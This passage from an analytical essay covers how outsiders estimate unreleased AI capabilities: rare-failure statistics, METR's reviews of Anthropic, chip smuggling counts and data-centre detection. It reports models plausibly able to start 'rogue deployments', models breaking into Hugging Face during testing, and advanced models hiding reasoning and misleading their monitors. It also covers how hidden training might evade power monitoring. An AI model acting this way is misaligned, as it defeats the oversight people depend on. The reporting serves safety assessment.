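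The figures are also hard to check. They come from OpenAI's internal code, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if two models both score 0.8 but one uses tokens averaging four bytes and the other five, the second is better, with an error of 0.23 bits per byte compared with 0.29. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819. Its AI chief suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons.

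Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a value they will not go below until they have better ways to monitor their models, but he has not proposed an initial limit or a date. The strongest argument for such a limit is that nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will come next. A large fall in loss gives an assessor good reason to run new kinds of test and to distrust an allowance based on older models.

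### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Even a model that anyone can test may do something harmful so seldom that testers never see it. Suppose it shows no harmful behaviour in 1,000 independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting this result is (1 − p)^1000. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 5% standard, is the one for which

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%.

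The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when a large number of trials n produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, a rate that would mean 30,000 harmful events over 10 million uses. To bring the limit down to one expected event in 10 million uses, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure.

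The rule gives a pessimistic figure with a known level of confidence but no central estimate. If an assessor starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, their median estimate after 1,000 clean trials is about 0.07%, or 7,000 events in 10 million uses. A different starting belief would give a different median. The pessimistic figure applies only if the trials resemble real use, and an assessor learns little from 1,000 polite questions about what happens when people try to trick the model.

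In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial that produces no harmful answer. A prompt that gives a harmless answer once might still have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful one. They measure this probability for each prompt, keep the ten highest values, and use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

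The method relies on a regularity in how −ln(p) changes, where p is the probability that the worst prompt in a set elicits a failure. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts tends to multiply −ln(p) by about the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts elicits a failure one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. Then −ln(p) has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will elicit a failure about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. Developers could thus use a test that produced no failures to predict that a larger set will contain a prompt that elicits them fairly often.

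Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and made forecasts for sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than those they had measured. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of set sizes and models, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

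More reassuringly, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The simpler method fails because the typical prompt gives little information about the most dangerous one. The researchers also applied their method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. It again did better than the bell curve on most measures, although a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour.

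Jones and colleagues did not give uncertainty ranges for their forecasts. An assessor could use their record to set a rough range, from a tenth of each forecast to ten times it, but the true value would have fallen within that range only 72% to 86% of the time. Their largest test set was also far smaller than the billions of queries that popular models handle.

They also assumed that future prompts would come from the same source as the tested ones. This is reasonable for ordinary customers, whose past queries a developer can sample. Attackers change their prompts when their first ones fail, so a forecast from a fixed set of prompts may be too low. Searching for the worst prompt addresses this more directly, but it can find failures too rare to occur in use and miss others that attackers would find. A developer worried about both customers and attackers would need to forecast from sampled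 prompts and search for the worst ones.

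## What outsiders learned about unreleased models

In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were not far ahead of those the public could use, but she gave no measurements. That September OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and models of this kind went on to improve faster than the older kind. Her statement may still have been accurate, because OpenAI might not have finished the new model when she spoke, but outsiders could not check.

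In 2026, METR examined unreleased models at four companies, and then at Anthropic alone. From the second exercise, it estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which many people had not inferred from the models on sale.

### Access to four companies' models

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

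METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it robust against efforts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR assessed the companies on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a release, since a model can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

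The executive summary gives no figure for how far the internal models led the public ones. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. Outsiders can therefore learn from the summary roughly what the best internal agents could do in early 2026, but not how large a gap to assume for any one company.

The terms of the exercise limit what readers can infer from it. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The four that stayed had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It reported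 no other important removals, though some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It contested few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free access to the companies' models.

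### Evidence that Anthropic left out of its own reports

Companies also publish their own assessments. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later METR concluded that something like this speedup was happening at Anthropic.

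METR saw more than ordinary readers did, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report had no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comment on, but relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A report can therefore omit much of what readers would need to check it, even if nothing is redacted.

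Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR compared it with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider who relied on the public version would have underestimated the pace.

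### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second exercise ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November. According to the passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR saw test scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR reached its own conclusions but relied on two Anthropic researchers to collect much of the data and do some of the analysis.

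The data covered models that nobody outside Anthropic had used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. When METR published its report, Model 2 was still unreleased three to four months after its training ended. This is close to the four-month delay assumed in the earlier extrapolation, but a model is not ready for sale on the day its training ends, and Anthropic may never release some of the three. METR's data also included an unreleased model from 2022, so the company has been keeping models back for years.

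METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. It found that the growth rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is well above 1, so chance variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but it does not account for the possibility that the index itself exaggerates progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

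METR then considered what had caused the increase and was confident that Anthropic had not achieved it by expanding its training compute more quickly. Todd, writing in the spring, had suggested unusually large spending as one reason for the sudden progress of Claude Mythos. Todd's evidence was that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. Outsiders could see the price but not the company's overall computing records, so they could not tell whether spending explained the longer trend.

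According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Staff told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants and that the models had so far contributed little on their own.

In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and because one person's speed is different from a company's. Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI made half of the work on a new model 12 times as fast but had no effect on the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish,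 the project would take 54% of the original time, so it would be 1.8 times as fast.

The estimates of Anthropic's acceleration differ partly because they use different data:

| Source | Speed-up | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | 1.15–1.3 | an outsider's forecast |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 | Anthropic's own assessment |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 | Anthropic's index, without the newest unreleased models |
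| METR, November | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Anthropic's index, with those models |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) | the index and all its other evidence |

Anthropic could accept METR's central figures and still find in its system card that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. But if progress is actually 3 times as fast, the same share implies that AI alone has made it 2.6 times as fast.

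### Why the released models suggested less

Mowshowitz had expected an acceleration but conceded that the released models also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in pace before or after. That interpretation became hard to defend once METR added the internal models.

An outsider who has to wait for releases may need many months to tell a one-time jump from a faster trend. Suppose a company's index score used to rise by 15 points a year, then rose by 25.5 in the latest year, or 1.7 times as much. The pace may have increased to 25.5 points a year, or it may have stayed at 15 while one unusual model added 10.5 points at once. Both explanations fit the year's total. Over the next four months, the score would rise by 8.5 points if the pace had increased and by 5 if it had not. That 3.5-point difference is hard to detect because a single model's score can easily be off by two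 or three points.

People inside the company can examine the next models straight away. If the single-jump explanation were right, four more months at the old pace would lower the average since the change to about 1.5 times the old rate. At Anthropic, the newest models instead raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times. This is moderate evidence against a single jump, because 1.7 is well within METR's interval and a second jump could have the same effect.

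An outsider could also go wrong by applying Anthropic's figure to the whole industry. Epoch AI's record score, which any company can set, rose at about 18 points a year between October 2025 and June 2026, compared with a longer trend of 14 or 15, an increase of 20% to 30% rather than 90%. The difference may come partly from the unreleased models and partly from Anthropic's starting point, since a company that is catching up can double its own pace without doubling the pace of the frontier. Todd noted that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch AI's index before Mythos, and METR itself listed the company's possibly unusual slowness between 2023 and 2025 as a reason why 1.9 might be too high.

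Mowshowitz also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who pointed out that companies can use far more computing power than their customers, even with the same model. His figure of 10,000 times as much was a loose guess, but AISI's tests have shown that a model can complete much longer hacking tasks with a larger computing budget. A company may therefore be able to do things with a released model that its customers cannot.

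### The evidence behind the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, say whether Anthropic had removed anything, and say whether the report's findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

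Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His argument is plausible, since a list of the methods that had doubled a company's pace would be valuable to its rivals. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and only people who have seen the full text can judge whether it is true.

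Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. This may be true of METR's main conclusion, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Raising METR's estimate to allow for the redacted evidence would count that evidence twice, because METR had already used it to make the estimate.

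METR's staff disagreed among themselves. Before the investigation, they had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder and Anthropic was not adding computing power any faster than before. Most who worked on the project came to believe progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. They were less sure about broader tasks with vague goals, since the index mostly covers work that a computer can check.

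The estimate may also have been too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in the latest data and the index had sometimes understated practical effects. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

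Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without the company publishing its methods. Until someone checks it, the public has to rely on the judgement of one organisation that Anthropic invited in.

### The Axios report

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sold. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models or to keep future ones for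 internal use.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that the new systems surpass every released one in mathematics, science and AI research. None of the accounts includes a test score, so "far more capable" could mean a few months of progress or several years. METR's findings about Anthropic are consistent with a few months, and METR has published nothing that supports several years.

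The two dozen sources may be passing on the impressions of a few people, since people at the same company see the same demonstrations and talk to one another. The articles in Infobae, Exame, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* all repeat one investigation and do not confirm it independently. Treating these accounts as separate evidence would be similar to the mistake American analysts made over Iraq when they based several judgements on one informant.

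The companies did not deny having stronger models. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Some named insiders had also expressed concern in public. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for regulating the pace of development. The letter is evidence of how worried they were, but not of what any particular model could do.

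Axios's sources also said that the most advanced models showed less of their reasoning and sometimes wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, reading a model's chain of thought, as METR did in the spring, will become a less reliable way to find out what the model can do or whether it is holding back.

### Proofs as evidence

In mathematics, outsiders can check a claim about an unreleased model without access to the model. According to Yeni Şafak, Axios credited an unreleased OpenAI model with helping to prove hundreds of results. It also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

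Exame names the mathematician as Levent Alpöge and reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had formally verified the proof. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics. If the verification holds up, it removes nearly all doubt about the logic, though people still need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. That is much easier than checking a long proof by hand. The OpenAI results are less certain as a group. Many had Lean proofs when OpenAI published them in October, but the company warned that the others might contain errors.

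A correct proof does not show how much Alpöge contributed, how many attempts failed first, how much computing power the successful one took, or whether a public model could have done the same. Only Anthropic knows these details. A forecaster can therefore treat a verified proof as strong evidence that people at Anthropic, working with its best model, can do exceptional mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the model can do so alone, and weaker still that the model is capable in fields where no computer can check the answer.

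### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to conceal

An AI company has commercial reasons to exaggerate what its unreleased models can do. When METR published its November report, Anthropic was planning to list its shares later that month, in what KSL described as possibly the largest public offering ever. Investors might pay more for a company whose models improve twice as fast as before. Saying that a model is too powerful to release can also advertise it.

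The same company has reasons to conceal its progress. Rivals may copy a method once they know it works, and regulators may intervene. Admitting that a model has crossed a capability threshold can oblige the company to pay for stronger safeguards. Alarming news may also worry investors. On the day Axios published its story, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK, though the timing does not show that the story caused the fall. Employees who want training to stop also have a reason to emphasise how powerful the models are.

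A forecaster can weigh claims about hidden models by asking how likely the speaker would be to make them if they were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a much stronger hidden model. If the company would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, its statement raises the probability only to 60%. If it would make the false claim just 10% of the time, perhaps because auditors would expose it, the probability rises to 90%.

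Actions that cost a company money are harder to explain as advertising. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. These decisions are fairly good evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling its models. They are weaker evidence of how capable the models were, because a mediocre model can also misbehave.

Anthropic's documents do not support always adjusting its claims upward or always adjusting them downward. Its August risk report understated the acceleration, although a company preparing to sell shares might have been expected to exaggerate it. Anthropic then invited METR in and let it publish the higher figure. An outsider who had discounted every statement by Anthropic as hype would have ended up further from METR's estimate.

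### What an outside forecaster can infer

An outsider should assume that a leading company has something better than its best public model, unless it released that model very recently. For Anthropic, reasonable central estimates are a delay of three or four months before release and a pace of progress about twice the old one. A pessimistic forecaster can use METR's upper figure of three times the old pace, which is better founded than a guess, but should not also assume an unusually long delay. METR's November investigation did not cover OpenAI, Google or Meta, so estimates for them should have wider ranges. They should extend downwards as well, because some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up.

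The delay may also become less predictable. Companies used to hold models back mainly while they prepared them for sale. If they now hold some back for months because they cannot control them, or keep some permanently for internal use, the best public model will become a worse guide to the best internal one. But one withheld model does not necessarily mean a long wait. Exame reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. Forecasters should estimate the delay from the dates when models finished training, where companies disclose them, and not only from the time since the last release.

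Inside information also goes out of date quickly. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. METR's March findings did little to help estimate the company's pace by October, and its October findings will not describe the models of spring 2027.

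## Estimating undisclosed computing power and government projects

METR could measure Anthropic's unreleased models because the company gave it access. Outsiders seldom get such access to a Chinese company and never get it to a secret government project. Analysts therefore use the chips these developers can obtain, the buildings and power they use, and the models they publish to estimate what they could build. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a shortage limits what a developer can do, but owning the chips does not prove that a developer has trained such a model.

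### Counting smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates how many were smuggled into China in 2024. Most of the estimate concerns traders who buy chips through shell companies in other countries. CNAS multiplied a range for the number of sellers in China by a range for the amount each sold.

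| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 38 | 75 | 150 |
| Chips per seller per month | 17 | 130 | 1,000 |
| Chips per year | about 8,000 | about 120,000 | 1.8 million |

The middle column uses geometric means. The outer columns multiply the two lowest values together and the two highest values together, so they overstate the spread. If both factors follow lognormal distributions, and their ranges cover 90% and 95% of the probability respectively, the 90% interval for the product is about 19,000 to 750,000 chips. Sales per seller account for about 86% of the product's variance on the logarithmic scale.

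CNAS also considered smugglers who set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia. It assumed between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them to China. The middle values of these ranges give roughly 60,000 more chips. CNAS gave a 75% chance that only the shell companies mattered, a 20% chance that smugglers used both methods on a large scale, and a 5% chance that its whole framework was wrong. The resulting median estimate was about 140,000 chips.

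The estimated number of sellers has some support, since reporters had found about 70 and verified 25 of them. The estimate of sales per seller is closer to a guess. The cases in the news averaged about 200 chips per seller a year, or only 14,000 for 70 sellers. CNAS assumed a much higher figure because some single orders exceeded 2,000 chips and because it thought reporters might have missed large professional smugglers. It also acknowledged that it had focused on how smuggling could succeed and so had probably underestimated the difficulties.

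As a partial check, CNAS counted 132 online listings for banned chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 chips. But some listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same chips. CNAS (2023) had guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips in 2023, or perhaps a few thousand. It also gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Its later median estimate for 2024 was eleven times as high.

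### Newer estimates and what they share

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median was 169,000 actual chips, close to CNAS's median, and its range of 66,000 to 440,000 was narrower than CNAS's.

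Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It multiplied sellers by sales, much as CNAS had, and got a median of 700,000. It also added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or left legal channels, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, it got a median of 530,000. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, but the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Nvidia located about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported, and nobody has shown that the rest went to China.

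The result also depends on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If they detect 80%, the true total is 1.25 times what they have found, and if they detect 10%, it is ten times as much. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text of its report gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note in the same report gives 10% to 60%.

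These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. Epoch AI took its range of sellers for 2024 from CNAS, and an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS total. Epoch AI also averaged the results of its own two methods, which gave a lower bound of 290,000, higher than that of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent.

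Customs records are a more independent source. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though differences in how customs offices classify and value the same goods could also explain some of it.

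Smuggled chips are only part of China's computing supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely through foreign cloud services. Even with an exact count of smuggled chips, much of the uncertainty would remain. Analysts know more about the worldwide number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales describes how to estimate Nvidia's sales by dividing its reported revenue by estimated prices, then comparing the result with the company's statement that it had shipped seven million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025.

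### The dispute over DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model close to the best American ones. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market, which would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. Many commentators took this as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of various kinds. The head of the American company Scale AI said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not legally have bought.

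The 2,048 chips were used for one training run, and the 50,000 were all the chips DeepSeek might use, so both figures could be right. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that a final run may take a fifth or less of a project's total computing. If V3's final run took exactly a fifth, the whole project would have needed about 14 million chip-hours, or nine months on the same 2,048 chips. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V3 as it described without a hidden stock of chips, but its account is not evidence that it had none.

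Later evidence supported the narrower claim. CNAS, which had reason to look for smuggled chips, accepted in 2025 that DeepSeek had developed V3 and its successor R1 with H800s, and noted that Chinese companies could buy these legally until October 2023. In September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned older A100 chips and had used them in preparatory work for R1. No public evidence establishes how many chips it had in total.

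In a leaked talk to investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators for the year, which he equated with 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for running a finished model. For training, he estimates that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's best, so the allocation would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 of those. He also thinks DeepSeek still uses Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, which makes the Huawei allocation a poor guide to how large a model it could train.

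### Data centres seen from above

Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images because they need cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains how analysts use such images to estimate the number of chips inside. They count the cooling units and use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. From this they calculate how much electrical power the computers use, then divide by the power each chip needs. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements.

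Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. That figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

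Estimating a data center's computing capacity from its power is less certain when its chips are unknown. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The Huawei site has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but 7% of its estimated computing capacity, because Epoch AI believes the site uses Huawei's less efficient chips. With chips as efficient as those in Memphis, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

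404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's datacenter database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is unmapped rather than secret, because the database concentrates on large, recent sites.

Even a perfect map of data centres would not show who uses the machines, because cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret. Satellite images also don't show whether a building is training a new model or running an old one, but a power meter on site might. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies operators who declare that they are only running models but secretly train one. Some could hide most of the short periods that the detector examined, but training takes days to months, and a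 slightly higher rate of flagged periods becomes noticeable over that time. In 1,000 periods, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 10 at an honest site, and about 30 at a site where hidden training raises the rate to 3%. One of the paper's statistical tests would still have missed 25 of the simulated runs, no matter how long the monitoring lasted. The method also needs the operator's cooperation, so it could help inspectors but not analysts working from abroad.

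### Whether anyone would find a secret project

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. They conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. In one test, a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Soviet biological weapons plants similarly escaped detection by satellite because they looked like ordinary factories.

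Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot be ruled out if the owner actively conceals the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and notes that some naval reactors can produce that much away from the public grid.

Neither paper gives a probability of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent searches that each have a 50% chance of finding a site will together miss it one time in eight, but if the same disguises work against all three, they will together miss it half the time.

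A site near this limit could still train a strong model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses on a given piece of text) for each token of training data. Cunningham uses this rule and a guess at the amount of data to estimate that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that some Western commentators consider frontier-class, needed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running without interruption at 30% of peak speed could do this in about 47 days. Experiments and later training could extend the project to eight months or more. Computing per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years the same 10 megawatts could support about four times as much computing.

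The supply of chips sets a looser limit. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster built from untraced chips could therefore contain roughly a million at most. This limit does not apply to a government that secretly uses a known company's machines.

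### What published models reveal

Open-weight models offer a more direct view of foreign developers, because outsiders can test them. AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged Anthropic's models by four to seven months, but this estimate covers only hacking and measures the time between releases. If Anthropic had finished its model four months before release and GLM-5.2's developer had finished two months before release, a four-month gap between releases would mean a six-month gap between finished models. If the delays were reversed, the gap between finished models would be two months.

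The lag is therefore a poor guide to a country's best undisclosed model. The developer of an open-weight model may have a stronger one that it has not published, and a military project would probably publish nothing. Any government with enough chips can download the best open-weight model and train it further, so an assessor should assume that a well-funded secret project has a model at least as capable. How much more capable it could be depends on the project's chips, staff and methods, which an assessor cannot learn from the published model.

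### Evidence and mere possibility

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that an American national project could gather the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. The figure reflects what the country could afford and is not evidence that such a project exists. China's stock of smuggled chips makes a secret project more feasible, but commercial demand would explain the smuggling equally well.

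An assessor can weigh evidence of a secret project in the same way as a company's claims about its hidden models. Suppose the probability that a project exists starts at 3%. If chips would go missing 90% of the time when a project exists and 80% of the time when none does, a report of missing chips raises the probability only to 3.4%. If a defector instead brings credible documents, which would happen 30% of the time when a project exists and 1% of the time when none does, the probability rises from 3% to 48%.

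A project that is merely possible should be included in the estimate, with a low probability and a size that fits the available chips and power. But a single figure may not reflect it. Suppose the best known model scores 170 on Epoch AI's index, and the assessor sees a 3% chance that a government has a model that would score 185. Ignoring other uncertainty, the median and the 95th percentile are both 170. If the chance rises to 6%, the median stays the same but the 95th percentile rises to 185. The assessor should report the possible project separately, with its probability and likely capability, so that officials can judge whether a 3% chance justifies a precaution.

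## Pre-deployment verdicts compared with later evidence

Outsiders may never learn whether an estimate of a secret project was right. They have a better chance of checking a developer's assessment of a model that is later released, because they can use and test the model themselves. But developers who judge a model dangerous usually add safeguards. If no harm follows, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous.

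### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations cheaply. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

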